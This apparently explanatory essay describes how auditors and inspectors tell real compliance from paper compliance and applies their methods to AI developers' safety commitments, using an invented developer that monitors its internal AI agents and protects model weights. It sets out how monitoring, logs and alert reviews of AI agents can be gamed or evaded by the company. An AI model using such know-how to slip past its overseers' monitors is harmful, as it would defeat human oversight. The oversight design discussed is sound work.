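# How auditors and regulators tell substantive compliance from paper compliance, and what their methods could show about AI developers' safety commitments

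## What paper compliance is and why documents alone cannot reveal it

Paper compliance means having the documents and procedures a rule requires without doing what they describe. Substantive compliance means doing in practice what the rule, or the organisation's own public commitment, requires. Financial auditors, workplace-safety inspectors and environmental regulators have worked for decades on telling the two apart, because most of what they oversee reaches them first as policies, training registers, maintenance logs and signed checklists. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable AI models have published documents promising to look for dangerous abilities in their models and to act on what they find, but outsiders mostly see the documents rather than what the companies do.

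A fire at a Pakistani garment factory shows how far paper compliance can differ from substantive compliance. In August 2012, Ali Enterprises in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. On 11 September, a fire in the building killed more than 250 people, many of them behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the arson does not explain why a recently certified factory had locked exits. An auditor who tried the doors during a normal shift would have found them locked, unless the managers had unlocked them for the visit.

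### Two different failures

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of the gap between formal structure and actual work in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt written plans, specialist departments, evaluation procedures and other formal structures partly because society expects respectable organisations to have them, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure interferes with the work, managers keep the structure but let the work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also thought that decoupled organisations would avoid close inspection, because it exposes the mismatch, and would rely instead on everyone assuming good faith.

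In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research on decoupling and argued that most of it had focused on the gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what its policy describes. They thought a gap between means and ends, where an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy does not serve its purpose, had become more common and more damaging. For example, a factory might hold a fire drill every month and log each one accurately, but use a staircase that would fill with smoke in a fire.

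Paper compliance is the gap between policy and practice, and most of what auditors and inspectors do is look for that gap. An inspector who asks to watch a fire drill can discover that a factory never holds one. But if the drill sends workers down the wrong staircase, the inspector will only notice if they know how smoke moves through a building. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar criticism of research on corporate social responsibility. It argues that scholars have studied whether companies carry out their programmes and should now study what those programmes do for the environment and society.

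The means–ends gap matters for AI because researchers still disagree about how well test results predict what a model will do once people use it. A developer could run every test it promised, honestly and on time, and still miss the danger. According to Bromley and Powell, when people try to monitor activities whose link to results is hard to see, organisations grow more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. So demanding more proof of conduct can close the gap between policy and practice but widen the gap between means and ends, if the people who produce the proof would otherwise have done the safety work.

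A gap between policy and practice also doesn't imply that anybody set out to deceive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, some of the decoupling was intentional and some emerged without intent. In a company that is muddling through, the policy's author may sincerely believe that factory workers follow it, so an interviewer who looks only for lying will be falsely reassured. A good test has to detect the missing conduct whatever the reason for it.

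### How auditors test a control

Financial auditors have the most explicit method for telling substantive compliance from paper compliance. They test controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch a specific failure. A control might be a second signature on a payment or an alert that someone must review. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that auditors of US listed companies follow when auditing internal control over financial reporting, separates two tests. A test of design checks whether the control would work if people carried it out as written. A test of operating effectiveness checks whether people did carry it out as written throughout the period, and whether they were able to do so.

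A company that uses AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with access to tools and files, might require a duty engineer to review every alert from the software that monitors them. This control fails on design if the software monitors only half the agents, however careful the engineer is. It fails on operation if the engineer sometimes clears alerts without reading them. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, so the control fails if the engineer reads every alert but has no power to stop an agent, even if the log shows that every alert was reviewed.

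Documents go a long way on design. Auditors can ordinarily settle it with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same papers and systems that staff use and questioning staff at each important step. Operation is harder. The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, and the order, weakest first, is inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, re-performance. With the duty engineer:

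- Inquiry means asking her whether she reviews the alerts.
- Observation means sitting beside her while she does it.
- Inspection means reading the log of alerts and the verdicts she entered.
- Re-performance means taking a sample of last quarter's alerts, judging them afresh, and comparing the results with hers.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, so executives' answers to questions cannot by themselves show that a company's controls work.

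Reading a log counts for more than watching the work. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the board's general standard on audit evidence, contains the likely reason. Observation covers only the moment at which it takes place, and people may work differently when watched, whereas a log covers the whole year. But this applies to records the control produced as it ran, such as an initialled invoice or a time-stamped verdict. A policy requiring engineers to review alerts is not evidence that they review them.

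Traces also have a weakness, because the company produces them. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors who rely on the company's own information must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. But the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so a careful forgery has a fair chance of going undetected. Even an honest log can mislead. It can show that the engineer entered "no action needed" four hundred times without showing whether she looked at the alerts. Only re-performing her review can test that, by finding alerts where "no action needed" was plainly wrong.

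Some controls leave no record to inspect. *AS 2201* gives the example of management's philosophy and operating style. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the chief executive's willingness to delay a launch, which matters more than most of what the company could document.

The order of the four tests is a professional judgement about financial controls, and the board gives no error rates for it. It applies to AI safety only by analogy, but the principle that evidence gets stronger as the company loses control over what the assessor sees does not depend on the subject.

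### The Justice Department's three questions

US prosecutors meet the same problem from the other end, after something has gone wrong. In a criminal investigation of a company, the quality of its compliance programme bears on whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether they impose an outside monitor. Their guide to that judgement is the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which the department first issued in February 2017 and last revised in September 2024, according to GAN Integrity's *An introduction to the DOJ Guidelines*. It rests on three questions:

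1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, which is to say with enough resources and authority for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

The question about design corresponds to the auditors' test of design, and the question about practice overlaps with their test of operating effectiveness. The question about resources and authority has no exact counterpart in the audit standards, although the standards also address whether people are competent and have the power to act. In its guidance on resources and authority, the Department of Justice tells prosecutors to find out whether a compliance program is a "paper program".

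Many of the suggested questions are useful because a policy document cannot answer them. Prosecutors may ask whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns, whether anyone has used the reporting hotline, and whether the company has tested the hotline by following a report from start to finish. They may also ask whether managers refused the compliance staff's requests for resources, and how the company's technology for detecting risks compares with its technology for finding market opportunities. Each question is easy to adapt to an AI developer. For example, an evaluator could ask whether a safety finding has ever delayed a release, or how much computing power the safety team requested and how much it got.

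The department says that misconduct does not by itself show that a compliance programme failed. If the programme caught the misconduct in time for the company to put it right, prosecutors should take that as a strong sign that it was working. Auditors, in turn, do not treat the absence of errors as proof that a company's controls are sound. Under *AS 2201*, the severity of a weak control depends on whether it could reasonably let a material error through, not on whether an error has happened yet.

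On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". A September executive order made this the US government's official term for AI in general, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) explains. An official said in the announcement that the department wants to see limits on what agents may do, real-time monitoring of their effects, and openness to independent testing. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI in the nine-page memorandum. This is an important limit, because prosecutors put these questions to companies that may have broken the law, and a developer that quietly neglects a voluntary safety promise may not have broken any.

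### What a passed test is worth

Simple arithmetic makes the case for close scrutiny more precise. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 comply in substance and 100 comply only on paper. An assessor reviews every company's documents. Of the substantive compliers, 95 pass, and the other five do the work but keep poor records. Of the paper compliers, 90 pass because they are good at producing documents. Of the 185 companies that pass, then, 95 comply in substance. If the assessor initially thought a company had a 50% chance of complying in substance, a pass should raise that estimate to only about 51%.

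Now replace the document review with a test that 90 of the substantive compliers pass and only 20 of the paper compliers. There are 110 passes and 90 are deserved, so a pass moves the assessor from 50% to about 82%. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{paper}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{paper})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{paper})}$$

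where "real" means a substantive complier and "paper" a paper complier. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.06 for the document review and 4.5 for the better test. If paper compliers pass as often as real ones, the ratio is 1 and the test carries no information about which is which, however long it takes and however much it costs. People often judge an audit by its thoroughness, by the number of pages and interviews. Thoroughness helps only insofar as it makes the test harder for a paper complier than for a real one.

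An assessor cannot make up for a weak test by repeating it, because documents that satisfied one reviewer will satisfy the next. Even if each document review were independent of the last, it would take 28 reviews, all passed, to match one pass on the better test. Similarly, under a PCAOB rule, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for evidence of poor quality.

When companies game a test, they raise the bottom number of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of paper compliers that pass. Suppose a week's warning lets 60 of the 100 paper compliers pass the better test instead of 20. A pass then raises the assessor's estimate that a company is substantively compliant from 50% to 60%, although the test itself hasn't changed. If anyone had a likelihood ratio to publish, it would become less accurate as companies learned to game the test.

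Failures are also informative. On the better test, without the warning, 80 paper compliers and 10 real ones fail, so about one in nine of the companies that fail is really complying. A pass is less convincing when substantive compliance seemed unlikely to begin with. An assessor who starts with a 20% chance of substantive compliance, perhaps because the promise is expensive to keep and nobody has checked it before, reaches only about 53% after a pass on the better test.

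The second formula concerns how many times to look. Say a failure is present in a share $q$ of cases (shifts, alerts, model releases) and an assessor looks at $k$ of them at random. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If engineers skip their review in 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 cases has about a 64% chance of including a skipped review, and it takes 59 cases to raise that chance to 95%. If they skip it in 1% of cases, it takes 299. Frequent neglect can therefore be found with far fewer checks than rare neglect. This makes sampling well suited to detecting paper compliance, since an organisation that complies only on paper presumably neglects the work often. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, so a single skipped review is a reason to look further but doesn't prove paper compliance.

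The formula assumes that looks are random and that looking at a bad case reveals the failure. Real inspections often break these assumptions. If the company picks the cases, or knows beforehand which ones the assessor will pick, those cases can be free of failures however common failures are elsewhere. If a look reveals a failure only with probability $d$, then $q$ becomes $qd$. With $d$ at one half, the 59 looks that gave a 95% chance of finding at least one failure give about 78%. When the assessor reads a log that the engineer fills in the same way whether or not she reviewed the alert, $d$ is zero and no number of looks will reveal a failure.

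### What AI developers have promised, and what is law

AI developers' promises began as voluntary policies. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks, to assess models before deploying them, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them.

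California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this binding. Developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe several practices, including how they assess catastrophic risk, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow it. The act also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Because developers must implement and comply with their frameworks, a gap between framework and conduct is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. But each developer writes its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification. The law therefore addresses the gap between policy and practice, but does much less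 about the gap between means and ends, where a developer follows its framework and the framework fails to reduce risk.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to secure the models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way of showing that they do. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to adopt a safety framework, conduct and document risk assessments, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

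The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Smalley reports that it calls for rigorous internal controls so that companies can make sure their technology works as planned and find and fix problems quickly. In audit terms, this is a promise to have controls, without specifying which ones.

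Some promises have no legal basis. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on keeping very capable AI under control. None of these laws sets a minimum share of computing power for such research.

### An invented developer

A made-up company, Larkfield, makes the methods easier to compare. It is an AI developer large enough for California's SB 53 to apply. It releases four models a year and runs several thousand AI agents internally, mostly to write code. Four of its five commitments are in its published safety framework. The fifth, about computing power, is in a blog post, so SB 53's requirement that developers comply with their frameworks does not cover it.

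| Larkfield's commitment | What it can show on paper | What substantive compliance takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test each model for dangerous capabilities before internal use and before release | Dated test reports with sign-offs | Serious tests of the version people will use, early enough to change the decision |
| 2. Monitor all internal AI agents and escalate alerts | A monitoring policy, a dashboard, an alert log | Coverage of every agent, and someone who reads the alerts and can stop an agent |
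| 3. Restrict access to model weights | An access list and quarterly reviews of it | No working route to the weights for anyone off the list |
| 4. Give 10% of computing power to safety research | A budget line and an annual statement | Safety researchers who receive that share and use it for safety research |
| 5. Halt if a model crosses a stated threshold | A threshold document and an escalation chart | Halting when it is expensive to halt |

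Larkfield could produce everything in the middle column whether it complied in substance or only on paper, so a document review would pass it either way.

The commitments also differ in how many cases an assessor can examine. Larkfield's agents set off alerts all day, so an assessor can draw as large a random sample as the budget allows, and the formula for $k$ looks applies almost as it stands. Larkfield releases models only four times a year, so the assessor may as well examine every release, as the PCAOB suggests for populations made up of a small number of large items. For the halt commitment, if no Larkfield model has yet crossed the threshold, $k$ is zero and there is no past conduct to examine. An assessor can then only test whether a dangerous model would cross the threshold and whether anyone at the company has the power to order a halt.

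## Unannounced and randomly timed inspections

An unannounced inspection keeps the date secret so that the company can't prepare what the inspector will see. The inspector sees something closer to an ordinary day than on a scheduled visit, which mostly shows how the site looks when an inspector is expected. How much closer depends on what people can change after the inspector arrives at the gate and before the inspector reaches the hazard.

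### How a surprise visit works

The agency first picks a site at random, by estimated risk, or in response to a complaint. It chooses the date separately, so it can inspect the plants it suspects most and still keep the dates unpredictable.

The agency also has to keep the inspection date secret, and a plant that books the inspector's hotel room knows when the inspector is coming. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to involve foreign drug plants in arranging its inspectors' visas and hotels. It stopped doing this after a trial of short-notice inspections in India, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2025 the FDA also promised clearer policies for refusing lodging and cars from the companies it inspects.

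Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enter most private workplaces in the United States without delay, at reasonable times, after showing their credentials. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an employer may insist on a warrant, which can give the employer some time. Mine inspectors can enter without a warrant.

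Under section 17(f) of the 1970 act, which OSHA's *Penalties* (2019) reproduces, anyone who gives advance notice of an inspection without authority faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. OSHA may give notice in a few situations, for example when a danger is so urgent that the employer should fix it before the inspector arrives, but normally no more than 24 hours ahead. Section 103(a) of the Mine Act of 1977, in the U.S. Code, is stricter because it prohibits giving anyone advance notice of an inspection for compliance or imminent danger. It also requires inspectors to cover every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year.

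*What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022) explains that Congress meant the ban on advance notice of mine inspections to stop the coalfield practice of phoning a mine to say that inspectors were on their way. The ban therefore covers everyone, including the mine's own staff, and even a brief remark can break it. In a case summarised in Whitcomb Law's *Kenamerican v. MSHA advance notice violations upheld in court*, a miner asked a dispatcher about inspectors and the dispatcher answered, "I think there is." A federal appeals court held that this answer was advance notice.

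Once inside, a sensible inspector goes first to whatever the staff could change fastest. Mine inspectors have sometimes taken control of the phones on arrival so that nobody could call underground. In a drug plant, the first stop is often the quality-control laboratory. An extract from Katherine Eban's book on generic drugs, reproduced by Chemjobber (2019), describes two FDA inspectors who feared that a plant in northern India had heard about their Monday visit in January 2014. They arrived on the Sunday instead, went straight to the laboratory, and found dozens of workers backdating documents.

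In general, a company can hide any failure it can fix before the inspector sees it. With no notice, that includes only what staff can fix while the inspector walks from the gate. Within an hour of learning about an inspection, staff can unlock a door, switch off a machine, hang a ventilation curtain, send an untrained worker home or put a notebook in a bag, but they can't replace a broken ventilation system or rewrite a year of records consistently. With twelve weeks' notice, the company can hide almost anything short of a badly designed building.

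### Whether surprise finds more

The FDA has had the best opportunity to measure this, because it has long treated domestic and foreign plants differently. GAO reported that the FDA's domestic inspections are almost always unannounced, while it has given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. From January 2014 to August 2015, it cut the notice in India to one business day or less. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*, a trade report, describes the programme as a success that exposed significant problems. But according to GAO, the FDA ended the initiative partly because it had set no proper protocol or criteria for evaluating it. The Sunday visit shows that a surprise inspection can uncover something dramatic, but not how much more the FDA found on average.

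The FDA began a better-designed trial in March 2022. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes a plan to conduct about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections across India and China and compare their costs and findings. By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Unannounced inspections had some practical drawbacks. For safety, the FDA decided to send two investigators to each one in the pilot, though most of its earlier inspections had only one. In the first phase in India, one team found that the plant had gone out of business, and two others found a foreign regulator already there.

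The trial also counts any visit with 72 hours' notice or less as unannounced, although some plants get less than an hour. A plant can backdate many records in three days, so grouping these visits could understate what inspectors would find if they came without warning. Officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

On 6 May 2025 (the date given in Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*), the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. No law had required it to give foreign plants notice. In the announcement, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign plants had advance notice. That is a reason to worry about foreign plants, but it compares different plants, so it can't show what problems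 the notice helped them hide.

Better evidence comes from air monitoring, where satellites can measure pollution on days without official sampling. Many monitors under the US Clean Air Act sample particulate pollution only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using 13 years of satellite readings around 1,193 monitoring sites. Particulate pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and more than 7% higher when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual legal standard.

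Zou's checks make weather or chance an unlikely explanation for the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days. There was no gap around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that shut down, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after monitoring stopped, even though the official monitoring calendar continued. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. The cuts in pollution were real, but most lasted only a day. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, which suggests that local officials, whose counties face the penalties, helped coordinate the cuts.

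The average gap of 1.6% is small, but it reflects the combined response of drivers and factories across whole counties. A single company that controls its own building can presumably change its behavior much more around published inspection dates.

The random-looks formula shows what secrecy is worth. Suppose a failure is present on 20% of days and inspectors make four visits a year, the legal minimum for an underground mine. If the days are random, the chance of at least one visit on a bad day is

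$$1-(1-0.2)^4 \approx 59\%$$

So a mine that breaks the rule one day in five has about a 41% chance of passing all four random visits in a year. Twelve random visits would raise the chance of detection to about 93%. If a warning lets staff hide the failure half the time, four visits have only a 34% chance of detecting it. If the mine knows the dates and can fix the problem overnight, the chance is close to zero however many visits the agency makes.

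### The warnings at Upper Big Branch

The formula also assumes that an inspector who arrives on a bad day will see the failure. Staff at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia worked to keep inspectors from seeing failures. On 5 April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners, the worst US coal-mining disaster in forty years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded in its December 2011 report that worn cutting bits on a mining machine had probably ignited some methane, and that the flame wasn't put out because water sprays were missing. Coal dust in the tunnels then turned a small fire into a massive explosion. Mine operators have to spread crushed limestone, called rock dust, to prevent such explosions, and the operator of Upper Big Branch hadn't spread enough.

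The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. When inspectors arrived, guards at the gate announced them over the radio, and staff on the surface phoned the crews underground. Foremen then fixed or hid whatever the inspectors would have cited, or stopped cutting coal. The crews worked miles from the entrance, so they had a long time to prepare even when an inspector went straight in.

The investigators also found two sets of books. The law requires mine examiners to record hazards in an official book that inspectors and miners can read. The company also kept internal production and maintenance reports for its managers, and some hazards in those reports were missing from the official book. An inspector who arrived unannounced could therefore still have read a false record. The discrepancy came out only after the explosion, when investigators could compare the two sets.

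The mine's head of security, Hughie Elbert Stover, told investigators that company policy forbade warning the crews, although he himself had told the guards to do it. A jury convicted him in 2011 of lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. The superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to obstruct the inspectors. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine-safety standards, and he got a year in prison.

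The warnings explain only part of the failure. MSHA's inspectors had cited the mine for hundreds of violations in the year before the explosion, so the warnings had not hidden its general condition from them. The agency's 2012 internal review faulted the inspectors for overlooking some hazards and for not using their strongest penalties. Even a secret inspection does limited good if the inspector misses the coal dust, or if the mine treats the fines as a routine expense.

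The practice continued after the disaster. In March 2012, MSHA complained that some operators were still warning employees of inspections, despite two years of tougher enforcement. International Coal News quoted an official who was especially angry that mines could evidently fix problems while an inspector was on site but ignored the rules the rest of the time.

### Whether inspections change behaviour

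The evidence that inspections prevent violations, as well as catch them, comes from other studies. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it hadn't inspected. All were in industries with high injury rates. Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

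The study wasn't quite a randomised trial. In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the pool for the random draw and had to build the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The department still concluded that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, since the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury records and trends beforehand.

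But the study compares inspection with no inspection, not surprise visits with announced ones. Firms may have become safer because they feared another surprise visit, or because an inspector showed them a dangerous machine and made them repair it. An announced visit might also have led to that repair.

Random visits had less encouraging results in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to give extra inspections to a random group of factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each following quarter. The regulator couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits. The number of inspections more than doubled,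 but compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong places. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When it chose, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In the researchers' simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three comes from a model they fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

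The two results can be reconciled by looking at which workplaces the inspections reached. In California, the comparison firms hadn't had an inspection for at least two years before the match, so a random visit probably reached workplaces that nobody was watching. In Gujarat, the regulator was already watching the plants it suspected most, and the extra visits went largely to the others.

This is a reason to randomize the dates of AI inspections more than the sites. Few companies build the most capable models, so an assessor could visit all of them. Within each company, the assessor could focus on the systems that seem riskiest and keep the timing unpredictable. Some purely random checks would still be useful, because the assessor may suspect the wrong systems and the company may learn what raises suspicion.

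### A no-notice visit to Larkfield

Larkfield, the invented AI developer, has promised to monitor all its internal AI agents and escalate alerts (commitment 2) and to restrict access to its model weights (commitment 3). A no-notice visit could test both. Suppose an assessor arrives at 9 a.m. on a random Tuesday, with a contract that lets her in. She starts by collecting copies, and leaves the interviews for later:

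- The access list, with every person and automated account able to read the weights at that moment, and every session currently open.
- The alert queue, with the age of each open alert and the name of whoever is responsible for it.
- The running jobs, taken from the software that assigns work to Larkfield's computers, so that she can see which agents the monitor doesn't cover.
- The logs of recent changes to all of these, together with an order to suspend automatic deletion.

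Freezing something here means taking a copy that nobody at Larkfield can alter afterwards. She wouldn't stop the agents, because halting several thousand of them would be expensive for Larkfield and would destroy some of what she came to see.

The assessor would have to be quick, because Larkfield could change what she finds faster than a factory could. Someone has to walk round a factory with a key to open its fire exits. A Larkfield administrator working from home could use three commands to remove 200 names from the access list, close 400 alerts and shut down the unmonitored agents while the assessor was still signing in. One chat message would be enough to warn the administrator, without a guard, a radio and a dispatcher. Larkfield could also write a script for these changes in advance and describe it as an audit-readiness tool.

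But computer systems, unlike mines, can record every change as it happens. If Larkfield keeps those records where its staff can't quietly edit them, the log will show the 9:04 purge of the access list. That entry would be better evidence than the original list, because it would show that 200 names were removed four minutes after the inspector arrived.

This is the case for tamper-evident logs, which let an outsider detect later alterations. In the usual design, the logging software computes a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the fingerprint before it:

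$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the $n$th entry, $h_n$ is its fingerprint, and $H$ is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If somebody changes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes too. Larkfield would send the latest fingerprint to the assessor every hour but keep the log. In June, the assessor could pick 3 a.m. on 14 March and ask for the entries. If anyone had altered them since March, the fingerprints wouldn't match the ones she received then. She wouldn't have to see the rest of the log, which may contain company secrets.

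Checks of retained logs still depend on surprise. A mine operator mustn't know which day the inspector will come, and Larkfield mustn't know which past hours the assessor will ask about. She can choose those hours long after it is too late for Larkfield to change how it behaved in them. She can also check far more than four days. If nobody watches the alert queue on 20% of nights, four random night visits have a 59% chance of finding it unattended at least once, whereas a year of accurate logs would show about 73 such nights. I expect retained logs to replace most physical surprise visits for routine monitoring.

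Fingerprints can't make an entry true, though. At Upper Big Branch the official examination book was already false when the examiners signed it, and a tamper-evident version would have preserved the false entries. The same goes for Larkfield's alert log if the duty engineer clears alerts without reading them. If nobody connected an agent to the logging system, it won't appear in the log, and the assessor will notice only if she compares the log with another record of what was running. Larkfield could also change entries in the hour before it sends the next fingerprint.

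A physical visit is more useful for checking Commitment 3. The access log covers the official copies of the weights, but a researcher may have put another copy on a workstation or a portable drive for convenience. An assessor who walks through the offices and the data centre without notice might find that copy, or a door to the machines propped open. The visit also creates a risk, since anyone with access to the weights could leak them. It would be safer for Larkfield's staff to type the commands while the assessor watches, or for her to have an account that can read the access lists but not the weights.

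### Who could make such a visit now

No AI developer appears to have published an agreement that lets an outsider make a no-notice visit of this kind, and existing government powers are poorly suited to one. An OSHA inspector could visit Larkfield's offices without notice, but only to look for hazards to its employees. California's SB 53 makes Larkfield's safety framework binding but gives no agency the right to check compliance on site. Federal agents with a search warrant can arrive without warning, but a judge will issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to suspect a crime, and breaking a voluntary promise usually isn't a crime.

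The European Union comes somewhat closer to unannounced inspections of AI developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and can evaluate the model itself, but it does so through a formal request with a deadline. European market-surveillance authorities can make unannounced on-site inspections, but they use them to check products, which can include AI systems, rather than to check whether a developer follows its safety framework.

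A developer could fill the gap by contract. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, could take the four copies on any morning without having to travel or be let in. For a visiting assessor, the contract would have to specify which systems she may see and how many minutes Larkfield has to produce each copy. It would also need consequences for refusal, similar to the FDA's power to act against a drug company that delays or limits an inspection. Without them, Larkfield's easiest response to an awkward visit would be to ask the assessor to come back another day.

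## Re-performing controls and repeating measurements

A surprise visit can show that an engineer was at her desk when the alerts came in, but someone has to re-perform her review to find out whether she judged them correctly. Auditors rank re-performance as the strongest test of a control, and regulators do something similar when they repeat a company's measurements.

Repeating a test catches people who skipped it or misreported the result. To catch people who have arranged for the test itself to give the wrong answer, the assessor has to measure the same thing in a different way.

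### An audit of one control

Suppose Larkfield's duty engineers must review every alert about its internal AI agents and suspend the agent if the alert is serious. The monitoring software raised 12,000 alerts last quarter.

The assessor starts with a walkthrough. She follows one alert from the agent's action to the engineer's screen, then to the verdict, then to whatever happened to the agent. She also asks staff about awkward cases, such as two serious alerts at once or an alert about an agent that belongs to a senior manager's team.

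The walkthrough gives her enough information to test the control's design. Twelve thousand alerts a quarter is about 130 a day. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 33 hours a day, so the control can't work with only one engineer on duty at a time. Suppose Larkfield keeps two engineers on duty around the clock, so the design passes.

The assessor then tests operating effectiveness. She draws 59 alerts at random and, for each one, collects the information the engineer had at the time. She doesn't read the engineer's verdict until she has reached her own, because it is easy to agree with "no action needed" after reading it. Then she compares the two verdicts and checks that Larkfield suspended the agents the engineer said it should.

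By the random-looks formula, if engineers mishandled 5% of alerts, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled alert. A sample with no mishandled alerts would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 5% or higher. Auditors would say that such a sample supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 5%. The total number of alerts hardly matters, so 59 would also be enough for a million alerts.

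An error rate just under 5% may still be too high, since it would leave almost 600 mishandled alerts in the quarter, and one of them might involve an agent copying model weights. A sample of 299 alerts with none mishandled would support a rate below 1%.

Suppose she disagrees with the engineer on one alert. She first has to decide whether it is a deviation or a reasonable difference in judgement, preferably by a rule she wrote down beforehand. If it is a deviation, her 59 alerts now support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 8%. She would have needed 93 alerts to support a rate below 5% with one deviation. She can't keep adding alerts until the figures look acceptable, because a bad control would eventually pass by chance.

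The cause of the deviation matters as much as the number of deviations. Perhaps the engineer misread one unusual alert, or perhaps nobody reviews alerts properly on Sundays. A random sample of 59 would contain about eight Sunday alerts. Even if all eight were handled correctly, the assessor could conclude only that the Sunday failure rate is below about 31%. An assessor who suspects a problem on Sundays should therefore sample Sunday alerts separately.

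All of this assumes that she drew the sample from every alert. Suppose Larkfield gave her a list of the 12,000 alerts that engineers closed, leaving out another 1,500 that expired unread. The true failure rate would be at least 11%, but even a sample of 5,900 alerts from the list would include none of the missing ones. The omission may be an honest mistake, such as ticking the box for "closed" when exporting the list. She should draw the sample from the monitoring software herself. She should also start with agent actions that ought to have raised an alert and look for the alerts.

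### How often auditors fall short

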